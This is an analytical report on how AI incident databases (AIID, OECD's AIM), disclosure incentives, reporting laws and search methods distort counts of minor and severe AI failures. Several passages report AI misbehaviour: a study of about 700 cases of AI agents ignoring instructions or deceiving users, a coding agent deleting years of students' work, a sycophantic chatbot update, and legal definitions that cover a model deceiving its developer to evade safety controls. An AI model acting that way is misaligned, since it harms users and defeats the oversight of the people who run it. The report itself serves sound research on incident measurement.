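The AIID received fewer reports in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a limitation in data collection, not a decline in incidents. Growth measured from 2022 therefore starts from an artificially low base.

Media attention affects some widely quoted figures. Booth's *TIME* article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) reports that incidents of malicious use, such as scams and disinformation, have increased eightfold since 2022. The figure comes from a tool by Simon Mylius and colleagues that uses a language model to classify AIID incidents. Part of the increase may be the database's recovery from a poor year. The same tool shows that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. AI use grew that year, so it would be odd to assume that discrimination had become rarer. Journalists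 may have moved on to chatbots and deepfakes.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) studies such shifts in AIM's data. It sorts the media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares increase, some rise and fall intermittently, and some decline.

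A theme's share of incidents can fall even when its coverage grows. Suppose a theme accounts for 30 of 300 incidents in one month and 45 of 900 in a later one. Its share has halved, from 10 to 5 per cent, although journalists reported 50 per cent more incidents. The 14 shares add up to 100 per cent, so an increase in deepfake stories lowers the share of every other theme whose coverage stays level. Such shifts also change the overall r when the themes have different ratios of minor to severe incidents, as the chatbots and vehicles did in the earlier example.

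### Do incident counts follow the volume of AI news?

If journalists wrote more about AI in general, incident stories would increase too. In a January presentation at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, the OECD (2026) showed that the number of reported incidents was rising while their share of all AI-related events in the news was stable. But according to the monitor's website, the share has fallen. In either case, incident stories have not grown faster than AI news as a whole.

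This fits the view that growing attention explains the rising counts, but it doesn't prove it. If AI use triples, accidents and product launches may both triple, leaving incidents' share of AI news unchanged. The share will also stay the same if three times as many reporters cover the same number of accidents and launches. And a stock-market boom can lower the share by adding stories about AI companies, even if the number of accidents doesn't fall.

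Dividing by the volume of AI news also leaves r unchanged, because both counts are divided by the same number. A useful correction would have to estimate separately how attention affects coverage of minor incidents and of severe ones.

Abraham and colleagues tried a more elaborate adjustment on the AIID's deepfake incidents. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to measure public attention, and the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on the software site GitHub as a rough measure of exposure. The raw counts rose sharply in 2023. After the adjustment, the increase appeared to start in March 2022, about a year earlier.

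The new date may be unreliable for two reasons. First, it falls in the year when the AIID was collecting fewer reports. Second, people search for "deepfake" partly because they have just read about a deepfake incident, so the adjustment may remove some of the real increase along with the hype. The adjustment also treats a fake celebrity advertisement and an emptied bank account alike, so it cannot show whether q_m and q_S diverged.

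### Waves of coverage after a severe event

A severe incident can make minor ones newsworthy. After a driverless car kills somebody, reporters treat a stalled car as part of the same story and look for other failures.

Abraham and colleagues may have found such waves in the AIID's 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. The number of recorded incidents surged after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and again after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Both times it returned to its usual level within six to twelve months. It surged again after an October 2023 crash involving Cruise, a robotaxi company.

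This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the AIID records so few vehicle incidents that one or two extra in a month can look like a surge. A separate statistical test for lasting shifts in the series found none in late 2023. Incident counts may also return to normal for reasons other than reporters losing interest. After the 2018 death, Uber suspended all its autonomous driving, which left fewer cars on the road that could have incidents.

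Abraham and colleagues did not correct the vehicle series for spikes in media attention because they considered such spikes brief. That may be reasonable for a ten-year trend, but a spike lasting six to twelve months can fill most of a calendar year, and a researcher who calculates r annually could mistake it for a change in the cars.

The records on chatbots and self-harm are a better example. Mengesha and colleagues found two matching AIID incidents for 2024, both suicides. Of the 12 they found for 2025, six were about individuals who had killed themselves, harmed themselves or considered suicide. Three were safety tests in which testers got chatbots to give harmful answers. The other three were composite accounts, including one based on a warning from the American Psychological Association about the companion-chatbot service Character.AI.

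Both 2024 records centred on a particular victim, but half of the 2025 records did not. More people used chatbots in 2025, which could explain the additional victims but not why safety tests began to appear as incidents. The more likely explanation is that the deaths had made the subject news, so reporters covered tests that might once have interested only specialists. This raises r because coverage extends to events less serious than the ones that prompted it.

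A jump in recorded minor incidents may be a result of media coverage of the last disaster rather than an early warning of another. In a wave of coverage, the death comes first and the records of minor incidents follow. Heinrich's triangle assumes the opposite order, in which a growing number of minor accidents precedes a major one.

A database can also help start a wave of media coverage. According to Abraham and colleagues, the AIID called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model" in a blog post in early 2026. Four days later, the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. An article like that may prompt other reporters to look for victims, and their stories can then enter the AIID as new incidents.

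### More reporters, less novelty

Over several years, growing coverage of AI usually raises r, while fading interest in familiar failures lowers it.

Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects increased media scrutiny. Atherton also warned against letting present harms become "part of the background noise". If they did, reduced media scrutiny would begin to lower the number of incidents recorded.

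*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 insurance paper, considers both effects and concludes that "we suspect underreporting heavily dominates". It refers readers to Abraham and colleagues and to Mengesha and colleagues, but their results provide little support for this view. The weak match between the AIID and California's collision reports shows that the database's coverage is patchy, and the gap between 12 incidents and millions of harmful chatbot conversations shows that it is very incomplete. Neither result shows that under-reporting is growing, meaning that the AIID misses a larger share of incidents each year. If anything, the rise from two chatbot incidents to 12 in one year suggests that coverage of that subject was increasing.

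The suspicion also casts doubt on the paper's main use of the data. The paper combines AIID incidents, lawsuits and figures disclosed by two AI companies into an index, and finds that from 2023 to 2025 incidents grew by about 100 per cent a year while use grew by about 350 per cent a year. Incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent, which the paper takes as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable. But if the AIID missed a growing share of failures because journalists were losing interest, that would account for some of the fall.

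The paper's own checks limit how much this matters. Without the AIID, incidents per unit of use still fall, but by about 69 per cent. Incidents in the AIID alone roughly doubled while companies' spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold. For fading coverage to explain that whole gap, the recorded share of incidents would have had to fall to less than a tenth of its 2023 level in two years, which seems unlikely because the press was writing more about AI over that period.

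Other evidence for fading coverage is circumstantial. Stories about robots declined after 2018, and stories about discrimination declined in 2025. Abraham and colleagues also found that vehicle incidents stayed flat from December 2020 to November 2024 while incidents per million autonomous miles declined, though that decline could be due to chance. Either safer cars or waning interest among reporters would produce such a decline.

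Both effects are probably present, but in different products. Driverless taxis have been on the streets for years, and a stalled one is no longer news in San Francisco, while an AI agent that deletes somebody's files is still unusual. In that case, r would be falling for vehicles and rising for agents without any change in the safety of either.

Atherton's remark and the suspicion in the insurance paper can also both be right about the same product, because the remark is about the number of records and the suspicion is about the share of incidents recorded. The fictional figures below start from the earlier example of 10,000 minor and 50 severe incidents and add one change at a time.

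| Situation | Minor, happened | Severe, happened | q_m | q_S | Minor, recorded | Severe, recorded | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10,000 | 50 | 1% | 60% | 100 | 30 | 3.3 |
| More reporters cover AI | 10,000 | 50 | 2% | 80% | 200 | 40 | 5.0 |
| Minor failures also stop being news | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 80% | 50 | 40 | 1.25 |
| Use also triples | 30,000 | 150 | 0.5% | 80% | 150 | 120 | 1.25 |

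Between the first row and the last, the total number of records rises from 130 to 270, even though the share of minor incidents that get recorded halves. Severe incidents go from 23 to 44 per cent of the database. Someone with only the records would conclude that AI failures were becoming both more common and more serious. They would be right that failures were more common, because use has tripled, but wrong that they were more serious, because there are still 200 minor incidents for every severe one.

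## When do developers and deployers disclose failures?

The company that built or runs an AI system is often the first to learn that it has failed, and may be the only one if no outsider saw the failure. A reporter can't write about a coding agent that corrupted a client's accounts unless somebody at the developer, the deployer or the client talks. Whether they talk depends largely on how much disclosure and silence would each hurt them, and that balance differs between minor and severe failures.

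### When silence is cheaper

Disclosing a failure can give plaintiffs evidence, lower the company's share price and prompt a regulator to investigate. Silence is also risky, because the failure may come out anyway, and the company then also has to explain why it hid the failure.

Suppose that disclosing a failure costs a company D. If it keeps quiet, outsiders find out with probability p, and the company then pays D plus an extra penalty C for the concealment. Silence costs p × (D + C) on average, so a company that cares only about money will disclose when

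p > D / (D + C)

Take a chatbot that quotes the wrong refund terms, and say that D and C are both $10,000. Disclosure pays only if the chance of exposure is above 50 per cent, and for a mistake like this it may be 2 per cent. Now take a driverless car that seriously injures somebody, with D at $10 million and C at $30 million. Disclosure pays if the chance of exposure is above 25 per cent, and with police, a hospital and bystanders involved it is probably close to 100. (All these figures are invented.)

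Cruise had to pay something like C after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. California suspended its driverless permits, partly because officials said that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise also recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles, according to *Whose Risks Count?*

A severe failure can still stay secret if outsiders can't see it. If disclosure again costs $10 million and exposure after staying silent adds $30 million to that cost, a 5 per cent chance of exposure means that silence costs only $2 million on average. The share of severe incidents that is recorded (q_S) should therefore be high for crashes and much lower for a medical tool whose fatal errors look like ordinary deaths.

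A fine for failing to report raises C, but perhaps not by much. In the car example, a $1 million fine would lower the threshold from 25 to about 24 per cent. Protecting employees who speak out could have a larger effect, because it raises p. The calculation leaves out a good deal. Many managers obey the law without working out the odds, and a company that wants a reputation for openness may report failures it could have hidden.

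Most organisations' failures seem to stay private. In a survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, 8 per cent of organisations reported having had AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent, according to Stanford HAI. If the 8 per cent rate held across just 10,000 organisations, 800 of them would have had at least one incident in 2025, over twice the number that the AIID recorded worldwide. The respondents may have counted events that the AIID's editors would reject, but the gap is large enough to suggest that few of these incidents reach the public.

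### Official responses in the AIID

The AI Incident Database (AIID) invites companies to submit responses to incidents directly. According to its *Defining an “AI Incident Response”*, a response typically explains what happened, why, and what the company has done or will do about it.

Few companies have taken up the offer. Of the 163 reports that editors had tagged as responses by March 2025, Richards, Benn and Zilka judged only five to be official statements that a developer or deployer made on its own initiative. Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016. Knightscope issued a "field incident report" after one of its security robots ran into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre in California. Google acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images, including racially diverse Nazis.

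In all five cases the company had little room to deny the failure. None of the statements detailed what the company had learnt or would do differently. Companies that only answered questions from journalists or regulators often blamed somebody else. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running articles by invented authors, said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote the articles.

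Victims with more power may get a better response. Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation, whereas individual users tended to get a blog post or a statement. Richards, Benn and Zilka rightly call this evidence tentative, since it comes from so few cases.

The five statements probably had little effect on the recorded ratio (r), because the failures were already public and the statements only added detail to existing records. Companies may have published other statements that nobody submitted to the AIID, so five is a minimum.

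### What companies tell their investors

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must warn investors about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. They do this in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and can be liable if the warnings are misleading. *Whose Risks Count?*, by Simeon Allmendinger and colleagues, tests whether these filings cover the harms that AI systems later caused.

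The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, dated from January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, and their labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. The researchers checked whether the company had warned of that type of risk before the incident, and whether it warned of the risk or reported the incident in its next filing.

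| | Disclosed beforehand | Not disclosed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | Covered: 845 (44.5%) | Eventually disclosed: 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed afterwards | Dropped: 7 (0.4%) | Missed: 950 (50.0%) |

Two incidents from November 2024 show the difference between "covered" and "missed". Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. This incident is covered because Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of that type of harm in its filings. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, which is classed as missed because Alphabet had listed no matching risk.

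Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves, or 1.7 per cent. An incident counts as "covered" if there is a warning that something of the kind might happen, which is a low bar. After 88 per cent of the covered incidents, companies left the relevant passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about the type of risk.

The pattern fits the idea that companies disclose what could cost them money. Filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. One reason could be that people harmed by a faulty product can sue or take their business elsewhere, while no particular person can sue over disinformation. Company size also matters. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. The researchers suggest that a single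 incident may be too small to matter to investors in such large companies. If so, the same injury could be material at a start-up but not at Amazon, which makes materiality a poor threshold for severity.

Disclosure has grown, with the share of incidents missed falling from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. This may reflect more candour or better boilerplate. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to disclose cybersecurity risks regardless of how exposed they were.

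The study shows that companies rarely use these filings to report particular failures, so a change in the filings will have little direct effect on r. It can't show how many failures companies kept secret, because it starts from incidents already in a public database. It also doesn't compare minor incidents with severe ones, and it leaves out 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents because no SEC-registered company was involved.

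### The legal duties in December 2026

Governments have begun to require reports of the worst failures. Mengesha and colleagues call the existing duties narrow and fragmented. None of the four duties below requires anyone to publish the individual reports.

| Duty | Who reports | What they report | To whom, and how fast | Status | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, in some cases deployers | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | National market surveillance authority; 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | Applies on paper, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 | No duty to publish |
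| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | EU AI Office; without undue delay | In force | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; 15 days | In force since January 2026 | Only anonymised yearly totals, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | DIGIT, a new state office; 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 | No, exempt from the public records law |

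The European Union's AI Act will probably produce few incident reports, if any, before December 2027. Its duty to report serious incidents applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) doesn't list that article among the provisions it postpones. But the duty covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, and the regulation does postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Act also exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their designs change significantly afterwards. Systems intended for use by public authorities don't get this exemption, but they have until 2030 to comply.

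Article 55's reporting duties for the most capable general-purpose models, by contrast, were not delayed, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The European threshold is lower than the American one, though it still excludes most failures. One death or serious injury is enough to require a report. For fundamental rights, a guide by Standard Intelligence describes a high bar, intended to prevent trivial reports. A recruitment system, for example, would have to discriminate against a significant number of applicants. The European Commission has issued a reporting template and draft guidance with practical examples.

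The California and New York laws cover only frontier developers, which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the New York law doesn't cover a business just because it buys an ordinary AI application. A hospital or bank that only uses a chatbot therefore doesn't have to report anything under either law.

New York and California both define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Actual harm on that scale is a critical safety incident, but smaller events can qualify too. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) lists loss of control over a model and theft of model weights (the files that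 contain what a model has learnt), if either causes death or bodily injury. The National Law Review adds that California's definition includes a model deceiving its own developer to get round safety controls. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not qualify under either law, because nobody would have lost control of the model in the legal sense.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments to bring it closer to California's law in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state opened a registration portal on 10 November. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that companies must disclose an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning facts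 that make it reasonable to believe so. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. Illinois will bring in a similar law, with independent audits, at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal in California where developers and members of the public submit confidential reports. The state will publish anonymised, aggregated information annually from 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025), and the law also protects employees who are whistleblowers. Those protections may well be the bigger change, since they make it harder for developers to keep failures secret.

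### How a reporting duty changes the ratio

The table below shows the same fictional year as before, with 10,000 minor and 50 severe incidents. A news-based database includes 100 of the minor incidents and 30 of the severe ones. In this example, a disclosure duty makes companies report 45 of the 50 severe incidents, including the 30 that the press already knew about.

| Rule | Minor, recorded | Severe, recorded | r |
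|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 100 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Severe incidents, public reports | 100 | 45 | 2.2 |
| Severe incidents, confidential reports | 100 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Confidential, but five new cases leak | 100 | 35 | 2.9 |
| Confidential, with one yearly summary entered as an incident | 100 | 31 | 3.2 |
| Public reports, and a tenth of minor incidents reported too | 1,000 | 45 | 22.2 |

A law that requires public disclosure of only severe incidents lowers r by a third, even though the harms are the same. Someone who didn't know about the law would see 45 severe incidents for every 100 minor ones, up from 30, and might conclude that AI failures had become more serious.

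A confidential reporting duty doesn't change r, because regulators know about 15 more severe incidents but journalists and the AIID's contributors don't. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange such reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help the regulators but add nothing to a news-based database.

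Leaks would lower r a little and would probably over-represent the most alarming cases. Yearly totals without names or dates are harder to use because an editor can't match them to existing records. Adding all 45 incidents would count 30 of them twice, while adding a single entry for the whole summary would hardly change r.

The existing laws would have a smaller effect than the table suggests even if the reports were public. Most events that a researcher would call severe, such as a fatal car crash or the loss of a family's savings to a voice-cloning scam, don't meet the American laws' definitions. An event that killed more than 50 people would be in the news anyway. Mandatory reporting is most likely to reveal incidents that no outsider witnessed, such as a model deceiving its developer, but the states will keep those reports confidential. American regulators' crash-reporting rules for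 automated vehicles are a major exception to this secrecy.

A public duty to report can also reduce harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study which found that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. If a duty to report severe AI incidents made companies more careful, the true number of severe incidents (S) would fall while q_S rose. In the example, if severe incidents fell from 50 to 33 and 90 per cent of them were reported, there would be 30 severe records and r would be 3.3. Neither the ratio nor the severe count would show that severe incidents had fallen by a third.

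### Voluntary reports

Some companies disclose failures that no law requires them to report. Facebook did this in 2019, when it announced that it had removed a network of fake accounts, some with AI-generated faces, that promoted a media outlet called The BL. The AI Incident Database treats the announcement as a response, though Facebook was the platform the network abused, not the deployer of the fakes.

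AI developers have since made such announcements regularly. OpenAI's May 2024 report described five covert influence operations that had used its models. In October 2025 the company said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, and by then its reports also covered scams and cyberattacks. Anthropic published several reports in 2025, including one in August about a criminal who had used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations and one in November about an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. Google has published similar accounts of attackers who used Gemini.

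The reports therefore shifted between 2024 and 2025 from propaganda, which had reached few people in OpenAI's first cases, towards break-ins with identifiable victims. A database that included these reports would show a falling r. Attackers may have become more dangerous as the models improved, but the companies also choose which cases to publish, and an extortion scheme makes a more striking report than a batch of ignored social media posts. The cases they can publish also depend on how hard they look for misuse.

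A company risks less by reporting misuse than by reporting its own errors, because an attacker gets most of the blame and the company can show that it was monitoring its product. Developers write about their own products' faults less often, and usually after users have noticed them. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering and explained what had gone wrong, but by then people had been sharing examples for days.

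A company that is open about problems can look worse than its rivals. One of the AIID incidents that Mengesha and colleagues counted for 2025 is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. They estimated that the incidents they counted covered two harmful conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Most of the increase presumably comes from composite entries like the OpenAI one. A chatbot company that never published such a figure would have added nothing to the total, however many of its users were in distress.

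Suppose two companies each have 1,000 minor failures and 10 severe ones in a year, and the press reports eight of the severe ones at each. One company publishes 200 of its minor failures. The other publishes none, and the press finds ten of them. The open company then has 208 records and the secretive one has 18, so ranking by number of incidents makes the open company look more than eleven times as bad. The value of r is 25 for the open company and 1.25 for the secretive one, so ranking by r makes the open company's failures look far milder. Both rankings are wrong, because the two companies are equally safe.

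If companies became less open over time, r would tend to fall, because most minor failures become public only when a company chooses to disclose them, while visible severe ones become public anyway. Some evidence suggests that openness has declined. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major AI developers out of 100 on how much they publish about their models. Stanford HAI reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then dropped to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in what companies disclose about training data, computing resources and the effects of their models after release.

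This is weak evidence about incident disclosure. The index doesn't count failures or measure what share of them a company has made public, and it leaves out the hospitals, banks and police forces that deploy AI. A developer could gain points by describing its training data in detail while disclosing none of its failures. The 2025 index also used revised questions and included new companies, so some of the 18-point drop may come from those changes. By another measure, disclosure rose over the same period, as companies' filings with the SEC covered a growing share of AI incidents.

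## What happens to the counts when monitoring improves?

A company can disclose only the failures it has noticed, and database editors can record only the reports they have found, but both can get better at finding them. A software firm that starts checking its coding agents' logs for deleted files will notice failures it used to miss. An editor who starts searching Portuguese newspapers will find reports that already existed.

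Either improvement would raise r in the earlier example, in which 1 per cent of the obstructions by driverless taxis and 60 per cent of the serious injuries reach the database. If people noticed every failure, q_m would double to 2 per cent while q_S barely moved, and r would rise from 3.3 to 6.5. If the database captured every published report instead, r would rise to 5.3. Better searching can't raise q_m above 2 per cent, because people publicly report only 2.5 per cent of obstructions and a fifth of those don't fit the database's definition of an incident.

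### How the OECD's monitor finds incidents

AIM searches the news automatically, so a change in its software can change the counts even if the news stays the same. The OECD describes the process, which runs once a day:

1. Event Registry, the commercial news service that supplies AIM, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM takes only events tagged with AI concepts such as facial recognition or self-driving cars, about 1,000 a day.
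2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same models then classify each article in the event from its text, and the event takes the most common label. If two of its three articles describe a hazard, an "incident" becomes a hazard.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the severity, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
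5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, AIM creates a new entry.

The OECD reports around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, while the running total grew by about 21 a day between late June and early November 2026. On any of these figures, AIM rejects at least about 97 per cent of AI-related events, so a small error rate can change the count substantially. If the models wrongly accepted one in a hundred of the events they should reject, they would add about ten false entries a day, enough to double a true count of ten.

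### The change of method in November 2024

AIM has used this process only since November 2024. Before that it used RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, which processed one sentence at a time. Software picked out the names in each sentence, such as those of a company, a product or a victim, and RoBERTa classified whether the sentence described an AI incident involving two of them.

The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports a test of the model on 245 incidents and 94 similar examples that were not incidents. The model found 90 per cent of the incidents, and 89 per cent of the examples it flagged were correct. These figures imply about 27 false alarms among the 94 non-incidents, or 29 per cent. Incidents outnumbered non-incidents by more than two to one in the test, but they are a small minority of news stories. False alarms therefore probably made up much more than 11 per cent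 of the news stories the model flagged, even though most ordinary news is easier to reject than the test examples.

Some of the old entries were odd. *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* (Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, 2024), a Slovenian paper by people who helped to build the monitor, describes a search for incidents connected with Slovenia. The search returned two, one of which was about Microsoft's rising carbon emissions and was connected with Slovenia by a remark that Microsoft used more electricity than the country. Another entry was about Apple's work on an "AI personality" to replace Siri, its assistant.

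The switch's effect on r is unclear. The old model needed a sentence with two names, which reports of a death often contain. A story about an insurer's algorithm overcharging thousands of anonymous customers might not have one, so reading whole articles may have raised q_m more than q_S. But a stricter filter may also have removed many trivial entries. Running both methods on the same month of news would show how r changed.

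The OECD says it is reprocessing the older entries with the new method to make the series consistent. On its website, the OECD described this work as under way in September 2025 and still did in December 2026, so researchers can't assume it is complete.

The OECD has almost certainly deleted or merged many of AIM's old entries already. Grobelnik and colleagues put the total at 12,883 incidents and hazards at the end of August 2024. Mengesha and colleagues found that the total was 14,530 in the first half of 2026, only 1,647 higher. At the average of 326 incidents a month that Stanford HAI reported, AIM would have added nearly 2,000 incidents in six months, without counting hazards. Because of these changes, anyone who adds new months to a file downloaded in 2024 will be joining two different series.

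### How one death becomes several entries

AIM collects articles about an event for four days after it first appears. This covers the peak of press interest, but the OECD warns that the software is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. The comparison with existing entries should catch some of these repeats, but it missed the blocked ambulance in Austin, which got a second entry eight weeks after the first.

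Severe incidents probably split most often because the press keeps returning to them. If a driverless car kills a pedestrian in March, the family may sue in June, a regulator may publish its findings in October and a trial may begin two years later. Each development can produce a burst of articles and another entry. A stalled taxi gets one story, if any. Nobody seems to have measured how splitting varies with severity, but a fictional example shows how much it could matter:

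| Situation | Minor entries | Severe entries | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry per incident | 100 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Three entries per severe incident, and two for every tenth minor one | 110 | 90 | 1.2 |
| Better matching removes half of the surplus entries | 105 | 60 | 1.75 |

In the last row, r rises by almost half because the software has improved. Splitting can also create a false trend. An entry about a lawsuit filed in 2026 counts towards 2026 even if the death happened in 2024, so deaths would appear to rise in a year with many trials.

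Mengesha and colleagues faced this problem when they searched AIM for their study of chatbots and self-harm. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite accounts, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The almost tenfold increase became threefold, and the numbers were too small to establish any trend. The researchers don't say how many of the discarded entries were duplicates, so the effect of splitting alone is unknown.

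The AIID's 12 matching incidents for 2025 include six individual cases, twice as many as the researchers found in AIM. AIM is the larger database but contained fewer identifiable victims, at least in this search. Both databases' counts also grew faster than the researchers' estimate of harmful conversations, which rose by a factor of 1.7.

AIM can also make the opposite error and combine many incidents into one. In March 2026 the press reported a study of nearly 700 cases in which AI systems had ignored instructions or deceived users. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records all of them as a single incident. The models labelled 14 of the 15 articles listed there as describing an incident and one as describing a hazard, and the majority label determined the classification. In August the same research project announced more than 300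 cases for July, and the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) also records these as one entry. Most of the cases did little harm. If AIM tends to split deaths across several entries and combine minor failures into one, both errors lower r.

### Searching social media instead of the news

The March entry came from *Scheming in the wild*, a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The researchers searched the social network X because they thought people who use AI at work would often post about its misbehaviour without journalists noticing.

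The search covered posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain words suggesting either deception or a shocked reaction, and include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. The last condition was meant to find transcripts, which are better evidence than complaints. The search produced 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420.

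A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. A score of 5 required clear evidence of behaviour that looked covert or contrary to the user's intentions, with an innocent error as the less plausible explanation. In all, 895 posts scored 5 or higher. The researchers then merged posts about the same incident, which left 698 incidents. To find duplicates, they compared reports up to 60 days apart and checked 14 viral incidents by hand.

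The number of incidents rose much faster than the number of posts:

| | 12 October to 12 November | 9 February to 12 March | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts mentioning AI and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

The researchers used the two lower rows to check whether growing attention explained the rise. If people had only been posting more about AI misbehaviour, incidents should have increased by a factor of about 1.7. The actual factor was nearly three times that, and the share of filtered posts with good evidence rose from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. Statistical tests also suggested that chance was an unlikely explanation.

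This rules out the simplest version of the attention argument, but not a change in what people post. Programmers may have learnt that a screenshot of an agent ignoring an order gets more attention than a complaint without one, so more of their complaints would count as incidents. The researchers acknowledge that better evidence or changed reporting habits could explain part of the rise. Wider use of AI agents could explain much of the rest, since companies released several new agents during those five months and the study didn't measure how many people used them. In that case there really were more incidents, but an agent was no more likely to misbehave on a given task.

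Later figures complicate the trend. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents for July 2026, nearly double the number for June. If "more than 300" means only slightly more, July's count returned to the level of February and March after a dip in June. Either the number of incidents fell and recovered, or the way they were posted or counted changed.

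If a database began searching X for incidents, r would rise sharply. The AIID contained only a small fraction of the 698 incidents, and the researchers describe most of the harms as limited or easily reversed. Exceptions included a coding agent that deleted a system holding two and a half years of students' work. The AIID added 108 records between November 2025 and January 2026. If its editors had imported every incident from the study, minor failures by coding agents would have far outnumbered everything else, and r would have jumped because of where the editors had looked.

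Some kinds of incident also rarely appear on X. Most of the people reporting cases in 2026 were software developers, according to Eastern Eye. A nurse who sees an AI system misfile a patient's notes may not recognise the failure as important, and confidentiality rules may prevent her from posting the evidence. The search therefore raises q_m much more for coding agents than for AI in hospitals or government offices.

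### Companies that look harder find more

A company's count of misuse depends on how hard it searches. American law requires online services to report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children any child sexual abuse material they discover, but doesn't require them to look for it. OpenAI says it sent the centre 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many. ChatGPT's weekly users grew only about fourfold in a year. OpenAI said that towards the end of 2024 it had invested in its capacity to review such material, and it also pointed to new features that let people upload images.

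The amount of content per report also changed. The 2024 reports covered 3,252 pieces of content, over three per report, while the 2025 reports covered 74,559, about one per report. Counting pieces of content instead of reports reduces the increase from 79-fold to 23-fold. We can't tell from these numbers how much of that was a real increase in abuse.

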